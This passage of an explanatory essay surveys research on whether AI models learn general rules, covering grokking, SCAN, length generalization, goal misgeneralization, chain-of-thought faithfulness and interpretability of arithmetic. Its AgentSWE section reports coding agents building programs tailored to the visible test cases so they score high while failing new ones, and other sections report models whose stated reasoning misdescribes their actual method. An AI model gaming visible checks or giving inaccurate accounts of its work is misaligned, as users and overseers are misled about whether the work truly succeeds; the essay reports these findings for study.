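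Because of this selection, the models would probably do better on easy questions in general than on the selected ones. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to assess reliability. A test that represents what users ask may find fewer new faults, but it gives better evidence of how a system will perform for those users. Humanity's First Exam is closer to a search for faults.

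The selection is less strict than it may sound, because some questions would pass it by luck. Suppose all five models had a 1 per cent chance of slipping on every question. The chance of at least one mistake in 20 attempts would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18,

so nearly a fifth of perfectly ordinary questions would qualify. Models would then get them right 99 per cent of the time in the actual test. The benchmark probably contains a mixture of such questions and ones that really are hard for some models.

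The way the seeds were selected also complicates comparisons between models. Four of the five models used to choose them came from Google and Anthropic, and one came from OpenAI. A question that one company's model got wrong may also be hard for its successor, which could have helped OpenAI's models in the rankings. The two models with the highest single-attempt scores, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are both from OpenAI. The size of this effect is unknown and may be small.

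Progress over time is hard to judge for the same reason. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models improved significantly on the benchmark over the previous six months. Some of that improvement is likely real, but earlier models had failed these questions, so a new model with different weaknesses would score better even if it made as many mistakes on easy questions overall. The bias may grow because Google is asking the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong.

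The researchers also required at least three of four human raters to answer each seed correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt. The best models were more accurate than the average rater on single attempts, even though the researchers had chosen questions that models sometimes failed.

Leaks should be less of a problem than they were for the Alice puzzle. The researchers wrote new seeds and published only 112 of the 544 prompts, so developers can't train their models on the rest.

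### Why pictures cause most of the errors

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Faisal reports that mistakes about positions, directions or paths in a picture made up 31 per cent, and miscounted objects another 23 per cent.

These figures are shares of the errors, not error rates. If 73 per cent of the prompts depended on seeing something in a picture, models would be failing equally often on those prompts and the others. But Kelly and colleagues also found that extra time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. We would expect this if a model had misread the picture, because reasoning for longer would not correct the colours it got wrong.

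Many of these failures therefore differ from GPT-4's failures on the Alice puzzle, where the model could read the numbers but couldn't reliably use them. In the neon-sign question, a model may apply the right rule to the third letter of each word but get the letter's colour wrong. A tester could check this by describing the sign in words, letter by letter, and asking the same question. If the model then gets every variant right, it can apply the rule reliably to a description but not to a picture.

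### Random slips, wording and kinds of instance

Astra's mistakes are too clustered to be explained by random slips, which would be equally likely on any variant. Its 2.2 per cent error rate means an average of 0.35 mistakes per family of 16 answers. If the mistakes were independent, Astra would get all 16 right in about 70 per cent of families (0.978¹⁶), and the remaining families would average about 1.2 mistakes each. It actually got all 16 right in 92.4 per cent of families, so the same number of mistakes fell in only 7.6 per cent of them, an average of about 4.6 per failed family.

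The clustering could still have two causes. If a model failed one prompt in a family on nearly every attempt and solved the other three, it would make about four mistakes, probably because of something particular to that prompt, such as its wording or a detail in its picture. It would also make about four mistakes if it failed all four prompts about a quarter of the time, but then the difficulty would lie in the task they share. A tester can tell these cases apart from the success rate for each prompt. The top five models solved every family at least once, so none of the tasks was completely beyond them.

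Sensitivity to details can look random until someone finds out which detail matters. Suppose a system puts every 1 January in week 1. Between 2021 and 2030, it is wrong in 2021, 2022, 2023, 2027 and 2028, the only years in that period that begin on a Friday, Saturday or Sunday. Over the calendar's full 400-year cycle, it is wrong in all 172 such years and right in the other 228. A tester who notices this pattern can predict that the system will also be wrong in 2033, which begins on a Saturday, and check this with one question.

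Four versions of the Alice puzzle are too few to show a pattern like this. GPT-4 might have failed because Alice had only one brother, because the puzzle mentioned her sisters first, or because of the particular numbers. With one to seven brothers, one to seven sisters and either group mentioned first, there are only 98 versions. A tester could try all of them and see what the failures have in common.

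## When does training on some instances produce a rule for the rest?

Most of the tests described so far used finished models whose training data the testers did not choose. In the experiments below, the researchers chose the training examples, so they knew which instances were new to the model. They could also change one part of the training at a time and see whether the result changed.

### Filling in an addition table

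Working out a weekday takes addition that wraps around. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, three days after Friday is 4 + 3 = 7, which wraps around to 0, or Monday. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 7, and its full table has 49 entries. The same arithmetic works for a week of any length. In a week of 97 days numbered 0 to 96, 20 days after day 90 is day 13, and the table has 9,409 entries.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on part of such tables and tested them on the rest. The networks were transformers, the design behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. Each number was a separate symbol with no internal structure, so nothing in the input showed that 13 comes after 12. The networks had to learn how the symbols were related from the equations alone.

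The most dramatic result came from division modulo 97, where *x*/*y* is the number that gives *x* when multiplied by *y*. Trained on half the table, the network got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved before 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after almost a million. Anyone who had stopped after 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise. The researchers called this late jump *grokking*.

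The same pattern appeared for other operations, including addition, when the training set was barely large enough. With more data, accuracy on the training and test entries rose more or less together. The rule took much longer to appear as the training set shrank. When the training set was around 25 to 30 per cent of a table of ways to rearrange five objects, each cut of one percentage point in that share lengthened the median time to learn the rule by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, training on 25 per cent of the table takes five to eight times as long as training on 30 per cent, although the network reaches the same accuracy in the end.

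Networks never learned the rule for some operations. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network memorised its training entries and learned nothing about the others, even when it trained on 95 per cent of the table. So a rule that a person can write in one line isn't necessarily easy for a network to find. But networks did learn an operation that was division when *y* was odd and subtraction when it was even, which is encouraging for the calendar, whose rules also depend on the kind of year.

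The test entries were scattered at random through the table. With half the table in training, each number appeared in nearly a hundred training equations. The network could not have handled a 98th symbol, because it would have had no equations from which to learn the symbol's meaning. Grokking therefore shows that a network can find the rule that fills the gaps between its examples, but this is an easier test than holding out a whole region, such as the 2200s.

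### Why the rule comes late

The usual explanation is that two kinds of solution fit the training entries, one memorised and one general. Training finds the memorised one first because it is quicker to reach, and then something gradually favours the general one. An obvious candidate is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the network's weights (its internal numbers) a little at every step. Power and colleagues found that with weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data as with most of the other changes they tried.

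*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) examines how a network's errors depend on the overall size of its weights. Errors on the training data are low whenever the weights are large enough, but errors on the test data are low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights soon memorises its examples, but its weights take a long time to shrink into the range where it also gets new ones right. Using this idea, the researchers produced this delay, called grokking, in tasks with images, language and molecules, where it doesn't normally occur, and eliminated it in tasks like modular addition.

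In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues offered a later explanation of why the amount of data matters. They argued that memorising each extra entry requires larger weights, whereas a rule needs weights of the same size however many entries it covers. Because training favours smaller weights, it should favour memorising only when the table is small. They therefore predicted that a network that had already found the rule would lose it if they continued training it on few enough examples, and it did.

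Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the million-step run on division didn't use any. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in simpler statistical methods such as linear regression, and could cause it by adding irrelevant information to the inputs. They suggest it may happen wherever the search for a solution is guided by both error and complexity.

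It is less clear how much of this applies to large language models. If the division run used the study's standard batch of 512 equations per step, the network went through the half of the equations it was trained on about 110,000 times. Developers show a language model the same web page far fewer times, and the page is rarely about one operation. Still, the result suggests it is risky to infer from a failure partway through training that a network will never learn the rule.

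### A million solutions to a sliding puzzle

The journalist Aatish Bhatia trained a small language model from scratch on the 15-puzzle, which he described in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (September 2026). The puzzle has 15 numbered tiles and one empty square in a four-by-four grid, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each solution as a kind of sentence. The first 16 symbols gave the starting board, the following symbols named the tile that moved at each step, and a full stop marked the end. A conventional program solved a million random boards to provide the training data.

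The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, and in 2,996 cases it made exactly the moves the program would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and the model was trained on a million.

Bhatia gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few moves, then lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It assigned its first wrong moves probabilities above 97 per cent.

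Bhatia's explanation is that random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. People find these boards easiest, but there is roughly a 28 per cent chance that the training data included even one as a starting board.

But solved boards appeared a million times in the training data, because every training sentence ends with one. The model also stopped correctly at the end of nearly all its own solutions, and failed on a solved board only when the board came at the beginning. Most likely, the model had learned to continue a solution the way the program would, and the program had hardly ever started from an orderly board. If so, the outcome depended on where the board appeared in the text as well as how rare it was.

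Failures on easy boards barely affect the model's coverage, which is still about 99.9 per cent. Training on another ten million random boards would do little to fix these failures, because only about three of those boards would be easy. It would be far more efficient to generate easy boards by making a few random moves from the solved board, then train on those.

Chess is a contrasting case. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model with 270 million parameters to imitate chess moves and then tested it on unfamiliar boards. A later version of the work, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, reports that the model consistently made legal moves, even on boards and in chess variants that were not in its training data. Ordinary games show how each piece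 moves in many different positions, which may be why the model's knowledge of legal moves carried over.

### Learning to "jump twice"

Researchers were building tests like these well before chatbots became popular. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published one of the best known in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their data set, SCAN, pairs 20,910 simple commands with the actions that carry them out. For example, "walk twice" is paired with WALK WALK. They tested a type of network that was common before transformers.

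When trained on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. In a second test, every longer command that contained "jump" was left out of training. The network still learned the one-word command "jump", and it learned "walk twice", "run twice" and so on. A person who knew all this would have no trouble with "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2 per cent of the longer "jump" commands right.

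The network scored about 90 per cent in the same experiment with "turn left" instead of "jump". The rule for "twice" was equally simple in both cases, but the network had seen turning left in a wider variety of contexts, because that action also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left".

Five years later, Lake and Baroni largely solved this kind of problem with a different way of training (*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, 2023). They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small made-up languages. In each language, the network was given a few examples and had to use them to interpret new commands. Words changed meaning from one language to the next, so memorising their meanings didn't help. The network had to learn how to combine words whose meanings it had only just been shown.

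A network trained this way got more than 99 per cent of SCAN's jump commands right. But it got none right on another SCAN test, where the correct answers were longer than any in training. The new method gave the network practice in using new words but not in producing longer answers, and the network improved only at using new words.

### Sums longer than any in training

Length causes trouble in ordinary arithmetic too. The method for adding two numbers is the same for five digits as for fifty, but a transformer that has learned to add short numbers perfectly often fails as soon as the numbers get longer.

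Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* A transformer looks at all the symbols in its input and picks out the relevant ones. Only some procedures are easy to build from such operations. The researchers conjectured that a transformer tends to handle inputs longer than those it was trained on when a short program made of these operations solves the task at every length. When no such program exists, the network learns something that works only for the lengths in its training data.

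Ordinary written addition is awkward in this respect because a model writes its answer from left to right, but the first digit can depend on a carry from the far right. In 4,999 + 1, for example, the answer begins with 5 only because of a carry that starts in the last column. The model also has to find the digits with the same place value in the two numbers, and the distance between them changes with the length of the numbers.

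To remedy both problems, the researchers wrote the numbers backwards, so that the model could handle the carries in order, and put a label before each digit to show its column. With these changes, models generalized much better to longer sums. The arithmetic was the same, so the improvement came from how the problem was written.

Later work built the same information into the network. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) gave digits in the same column the same position number. A one-layer transformer trained on sums of up to 30 digits could then add numbers of up to 200 digits. The extension is impressive, but the researchers supplied an important part of the rule by telling the network which digits belong together. Someone who wanted a network to handle dates in 2287 could similarly give it the number of days since a fixed date, but that would leave it little of the calendar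 to learn.

Even a good format doesn't guarantee that a model will generalize to longer numbers. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) found that models trained to add numbers of up to 40 digits could add 100-digit numbers, but their success varied greatly with the random seed, as it had for D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers.

### Thousands of game levels

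In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and receives a reward when they work, so nobody has to supply the right answers. For years, researchers commonly tested game-playing systems on the same levels they had trained them on. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) changed this with CoinRun, a game in which a program generates each level and the player has to get past obstacles to reach a coin.

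Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of up to 16,000 video game levels, then tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on old ones, and there was still a noticeable gap with 16,000. A larger network narrowed the gap, so the number of levels wasn't the only factor. Cobbe and other colleagues later found that in some of the 16 games in Procgen, a follow-up benchmark, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

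These numbers are discouraging for the calendar, because a person might need only a few levels to see how such a game works. But the agents also had to learn from scratch how to see the screen and control the character, so they used some of those thousands of levels to learn things the person already knew.

Testing on new levels did not reveal everything, however. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) tested agents trained on this version in levels where the coin was elsewhere. The agents still avoided obstacles well, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, because the thousands of training levels varied in almost every respect except the coin's position. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

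### Written reasoning on unfamiliar problems

Language models do much better on many date questions and puzzles when they write out their reasoning, a technique called chain-of-thought. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked whether such reasoning extends beyond the kinds of problem in the training data in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained models from scratch on strings of letters so that no other training data could affect the results.

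The models learned two operations. One replaces every letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. For each problem, the model had to apply two operations in a row and write down the steps as well as the answer.

The models got 100 per cent right on pairs of operations from the training data. The researchers then trained on three of the four possible pairs (replace then replace, replace then shift, and shift then replace) and tested on the fourth, shift then shift. The models wrote the correct reasoning every time but got only 0.01 per cent of the answers right. They failed just as badly when the researchers left out "replace then replace" instead, even though "replace" moves every letter 13 places in the alphabet, so doing it twice gives back the original string.

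Replacing and shifting give the same answer in either order. A model that had learned only one order and was then asked for the other gave the right answer every time but wrote the wrong steps, so its written reasoning was a poor guide to whether it had followed the instructions.

Zhao and colleagues also report a score of zero on problems with an operation that was absent from training. This matters less than the 0.01 per cent result, because a model can't learn what the symbol for the shift operation means without seeing it in training, just as the networks in the grokking experiments couldn't have learned the meaning of a 98th symbol. The models that produced the 0.01 per cent result had seen both operations, in both positions.

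Even so, training on three pairs is very narrow. A model can do equally well on them by learning three whole procedures, so it doesn't have to treat the operations as separate parts that it can recombine. Lake and Baroni's network, by contrast, learned to recombine words after practising on a long series of languages.

The study's most revealing result may be how few examples repaired the failure. When about 15 in every 100,000 training examples were of the missing kind, the models generally learned to solve such problems quickly. They must already have learned most of what they needed, because if they had been memorising strings one by one, so few examples could have corrected only a tiny share of the answers.

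Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings could not handle strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters until there were four. Small changes to the wording of a problem also worsened performance, much as they did for the models fine-tuned on 60,011 date questions.

The paper supports its conclusion with a theorem. It says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

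*R*(test) ≤ *R*(training) + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(log(1/δ) / 2*n*).

Here *R*(test) is the expected error on the test distribution, *R*(training) is the average error on the *n* training examples, *B* is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 to 1. The limit on the expected test error rises as Δ increases.

But this is only an upper limit. If a system learns from dates before 2200 and the tester asks only about later ones, the distributions don't overlap, so Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*. No error can be larger than *B*, so the theorem doesn't rule out any error. Yet a program that uses the Thursday rule would make no errors on either set of dates. The formula doesn't determine whether a system will fail outside its training distribution, so this has to be tested by experiment.

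Critics have also questioned how much such a simple setting can show about reasoning. The software engineer Sean Goedecke objected in a 2025 blog post that the models were tiny, and that shuffling letters leaves no room for what makes written reasoning useful, such as trying an approach and then abandoning it. The objection about size is now somewhat weaker, because Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models with up to 3 billion parameters, and in two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion, that they fine-tuned on these problems. The other objection still stands, and the researchers acknowledge that their letter strings may not capture the richness of natural language.

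### Does reinforcement learning extend further?

The reasoning models that did much better on the Alice puzzles were trained partly by reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers might teach a model something more general than copying worked solutions does.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* with a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, with the new values given in the instructions. The model began with a success rate of 11.5 per cent under the new rule. Training on worked solutions cut this to 3.4 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0 per cent, which is still far from mastery.

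In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on generated mathematics problems and tested them on harder ones. The models improved notably on more complex problems of the same type, much less on problems that required them to combine skills they had practised separately, and little or not at all on problems that needed an unfamiliar approach.

A hobby project, *Let's teach an LLM to play a game* (2026), tried something similar with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. The solution for four discs uses the solution for three twice, with one extra move in between, so a player who understands the three-disc solution can extend it to any number of discs. The project's author rewarded a small model, Phi-1.5, for solving easy versions and describes the results on harder ones as mixed but mostly negative. Results from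 one small 2023 model are weak evidence about current ones, and the author does not claim to be an AI researcher.

Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning teaches models new methods. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after this training. The trained models were more likely to be right on a single attempt, but the original models solved more of the problems when both were given many attempts. This suggests that training had mostly made the models more likely to use methods they already had. In that case, training could make an unreliable rule reliable but could not supply a missing one.

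In response to the earlier result, *ProRL* (2025) tested a much longer training run on a wider range of problems, including puzzles from the generators that Stojanovski and colleagues built. After more than 2,000 training steps, the model solved some kinds of problem that the original model had failed on every attempt. The two results can both be right because the training differed in length and variety. As with grokking, researchers who stop training early may see only part of what it can do.

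### Programs built from two examples

The same problem arises when an AI system writes a program instead of learning a task itself. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents (language models that write and run software) to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs or answering questions about a database. Each coding agent received a written description of the job and two example cases, and it could test its program on those cases and see the scores as it worked. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on six new cases.

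Five models each attempted ten such jobs. In 11 of the 50 attempts, the finished program scored at least 90 out of 100 on the two visible cases. Those 11 programs averaged 9.9 on the new cases. All 50 averaged 11.2, so the other 39 must have averaged about 11.6. The programs that scored highest on the visible cases therefore did no better on the new ones than the rest.

According to Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026), the model Qwen3.6 wrote a 2,073-line program for the database job that scored 99 on the visible cases. Like the lookup table in the calendar examples, the program looked for phrases from the two examples it was given and ran queries that the model had prepared for them. It failed all six new cases, five because it didn't recognise the type of request and one because it referred to a table that didn't exist.

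Overfitting to the examples does not explain all the low scores. The researchers traced 270 runs on new cases, and 157 of them failed a basic check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. The new cases also covered requirements that the two examples left out, so a program could do badly because it lacked whole features, even if none of its code was tailored to the examples.

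However, unlike the networks in the earlier experiments, the coding agents had a written description of everything that the new cases would test. They didn't have to guess the rule from examples alone, as a learner must guess the length of the year from the weeks of 2021 to 2025, but they still built programs that worked mainly for the examples. Feedback didn't always help either. One of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made ten attempts to add features to existing agents. In eight of them, the feedback identified a broken requirement, and the finished program still broke that requirement on new cases.

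The researchers also varied the number of visible cases for two jobs, with three attempts at each number. Going from none to two raised the average score from 0 to 34.3 for translating PDFs and from 4.2 to 33.5 for making slides. Going from two to four made no real difference to the PDF score and lowered the slides score to 15.2. With only three attempts, that drop could be partly chance, since the same model can build very different programs from the same instructions. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's three attempts at a tutoring job scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

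In five other tasks, the coding agents had to improve a working agent, and the visible and new cases came from the same pool. Even so, the average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and only 1.8 on the new ones. Part of the gap arises because the researchers chose the final version with the highest score on the visible cases, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. Some programs also relied on fixed instructions for the visible types of task. On one benchmark, such a program gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the new ones.

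The exact scores for the newly built agents call for some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the tasks, was one of the five models and graded the results. However, the researchers checked the drafts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. The study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

The researchers also tried telling the coding agent to write extra test cases and run its program on them. The average PDF score rose from 39.2 to 48.9, but individual attempts varied by more than that increase, and the slides score hardly changed. A model that has misread the requirement may write test cases with the same misreading, and its program will then pass them.

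## Can a model's internal workings show whether it uses a rule?

Two systems can give the same answer to every question a tester asks and still differ on the next one, and looking inside them may show why. If a tester opens a calendar program and finds the Thursday rule in its code, the tester doesn't need to try 2027 and 2311 separately, because the program takes the same steps for both. If the code contains a list of long years instead, the tester has to check every entry.

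A language model has no code like this to read. Training produces numbers called weights, which the network uses to compute further numbers, called activations, from each input. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out the network's procedure from its weights and activations. Kripke's sceptic, who asked whether a person meant plus or "quus", could reinterpret any procedure they found, but a tester only needs to predict what the system will do with untested dates.

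### Adding weekdays on a circle

The clearest case is a small transformer that adds modulo 113, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually got nearly all the others right.

Its method is easier to follow with the seven days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle so that each is a seventh of a turn (about 51.4°) after the one before. If Monday is at 0°, Friday is at 205.7°. Going forward three days adds 154.3°, which brings the total to 360°, or Monday again. The method needs no separate step for the end of the week because 360° and 0° are the same point on the circle.

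The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, and adds the angles with a formula from school trigonometry,

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*,

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives every possible answer *c* a score. For weekdays *a* + *b*, the score would be

cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/7),

which is 1 for the right day and at most 0.62 for any other.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close to tell apart reliably. The network solves this by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart instead of one. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

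Patterns like these could be a side effect of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network. Its predictions got much worse when they removed any one of the five circles from its final scores, and slightly better when they kept only the five circles. A network that relied on memorised sums should have done badly with only the circles. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons (units that each compute a single number) in one layer with simple formulas made of sines and cosines, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

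The mechanism works the same way for pairs the network trained on and pairs it didn't, so the network should succeed on both. The researchers could check this because the whole table was small enough to test. In a larger domain, the mechanism might be the best evidence available. Inspection can also reveal a rule before tests do. In this network, the circles began to form thousands of training steps before the score on new pairs jumped.

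### The same sums by another method

Finding that a network arranges numbers in a circle doesn't show which method it uses to add them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some used a method called the Clock, adding angles as Nanda and colleagues' network did. In others, the researchers fixed the attention mechanism, which normally lets a transformer vary how much it uses each part of the input. These networks also arranged the numbers in circles and got every sum right, but they used a different method, called the Pizza.

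A Pizza network finds the midpoint of the two numbers on the circle. With seven numbers, the pairs 0 and 3, 1 and 2, and 4 and 6 each add up to 3 modulo 7, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can determine the answer from the line closest to the midpoint.

This method is less reliable when two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, and so are 2 and 8, so both midpoints are at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10.

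Pizza networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When the researchers kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent, and with six it got every sum right, even though each circle on its own is a procedure that fails on some sums.

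Many networks did neither. Among those that learned the task perfectly, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones had circles. The researchers left most of the other methods unexplained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies the different methods.

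A network's method can also look messy only because researchers are analysing it in the wrong way. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use a much less orderly method than those that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that earlier researchers had looked for patterns suited to adding the numbers themselves, while the networks were multiplying by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. A network that stores these exponents can multiply 2 by 6 by adding 2 and 3 on a circle, because the powers of 3 repeat every six steps. So when researchers find no rule inside a network, it may still use one that they didn't recognise.

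### Circles in language models

These small networks learned only arithmetic. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on ordinary text also place the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another.

To test whether the models use these circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced Monday's position on the circle with another day's, and set the rest of the activations for that word to their average. This shifted the models towards the answer for the new day. In the early layers, this change worked almost as well as replacing all the activations.

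A model can represent the days of the week as a circle and still fail at arithmetic with them. Of 49 weekday questions, Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 also represents the days as a circle, but it got only 8 right, about as many as it would by guessing.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, dispute that the circle does the adding. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models Engels and colleagues used. When asked which month is six months after August, the model seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14. When they repeated this across all the month questions, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too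 high as matches. Copying activations from 6 + 8 into a question about months made it answer February.

The model's errors fit this account better than they fit a rotation. If the model were rotating around a circle, going past the end of the week would be no harder than any other move, but Llama-3.1-8B got 95.2 per cent of weekday questions right when the answer fell within the same Monday-to-Sunday week and only 64.9 per cent when it didn't. On month questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the researchers could still recover the correct sum (30) in 63 per cent of their attempts. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

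Engels and colleagues' experiment is compatible with this, because they changed the day before the model had done the sum. Changing the first number typed into a calculator changes the answer however the calculator adds. Their result shows that the model uses the circle to identify which day the question is about, but not that it adds by moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues' account fits weekdays less well than months. Some of their experiments worked best if Monday counted as 5 and others if Saturday counted as 0, and they don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

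A circle can also suggest more detail than a model uses. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, as it would if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that clock times move a day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and that phrases such as "very rainy" move it about as much. Pushing a day halfway towards its neighbour changed the time a model predicted by only about a minute. An equally large push in a direction linked to early and late times changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states, which happen to lie in a circle.

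### What a seven-day circle leaves out

Even a perfect circle would handle only the last step in finding a weekday. For example, 1 March 2100 is 36,584 days after 1 January 2000, which was a Saturday. That is 5,226 weeks and two days, so 1 March 2100 is a Monday. A circle can take a system from Saturday to Monday once the system has worked out that two days are left over. To do that, it has to count the days, which depends on the lengths of the months and on which years are leap years.

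A system that wrongly gives 2100 a 29 February would answer Tuesday, even if its circle were flawless. The circle doesn't contain the exceptions for week numbers either, since the order of the days doesn't show which years have a week 53. None of these studies traced how a model counts the days between two dates or finds an ISO week, so they don't show that a language model has learned the calendar rules.

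### Arithmetic from partial methods

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), however, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found no single procedure that carried out a calculation from start to finish. They examined individual neurons while language models did ordinary arithmetic. A small share of the neurons did most of the computation, and each responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range. The researchers classified one neuron, for example, as promoting answers between 4 and 6. The models reached the right answer because many neurons each added a little weight to it, a method the researchers called a "bag of heuristics".

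In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that it combines partial methods. One path through the network estimates roughly how large the answer is. Another works out the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95.

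These two paths can be enough to produce a correct answer. If the estimate is never off by more than 4, only one number within 4 of it has the right last digit. But if the estimate is off by 6, the nearest number with the right last digit is off by exactly 10. A tester could therefore look for this kind of error in the model's wrong answers.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of adding. The model's explanation gives a correct rule for addition, but it isn't evidence that the model follows it. Likewise, a tester shouldn't conclude that a model uses the Thursday rule just because the model can recite it.

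It isn't always clear whether such findings point to a patchwork or a rule. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for plain addition, most of which it also uses for months, weekdays and hours. Two of these neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and others respond to patterns that repeat every five or ten numbers. Each looks like a heuristic on its own, but together they look like parts of one method of addition. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) presents evidence for both heuristics and more structured methods, and describes a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as still an open problem.

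### What causal tests can miss

A model may not use a pattern found in its activations, as GPT-2's unused circle shows. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. The simplest way is to remove part of the network. When Feucht and colleagues removed the 28 neurons, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on addition fell from 95 to 24 per cent. Removing all the other neurons of the same type in that layer instead lowered it only to 86 per cent.

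Removal can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Copying activations from one question to another is more informative, because an explanation has to predict the model's new answer, such as 14 or February, and not just a drop in accuracy. But a successful change doesn't show that researchers have found everything that matters. To steer the model towards a chosen sum, Feucht and colleagues had to make the relevant signals ten times as strong as normal, which suggests that other parts of the network were also affecting the answer.

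A partial explanation is most likely to miss the cases where a model fails. Feucht and colleagues searched for the relevant activations using only questions that the model had answered correctly. They also left the conversion from sum to month or weekday for later work, though many of the errors seem to arise there. When they kept only the 28 neurons in that layer, the lost accuracy came mostly from sums of two large numbers, so their explanation is weaker for those sums.

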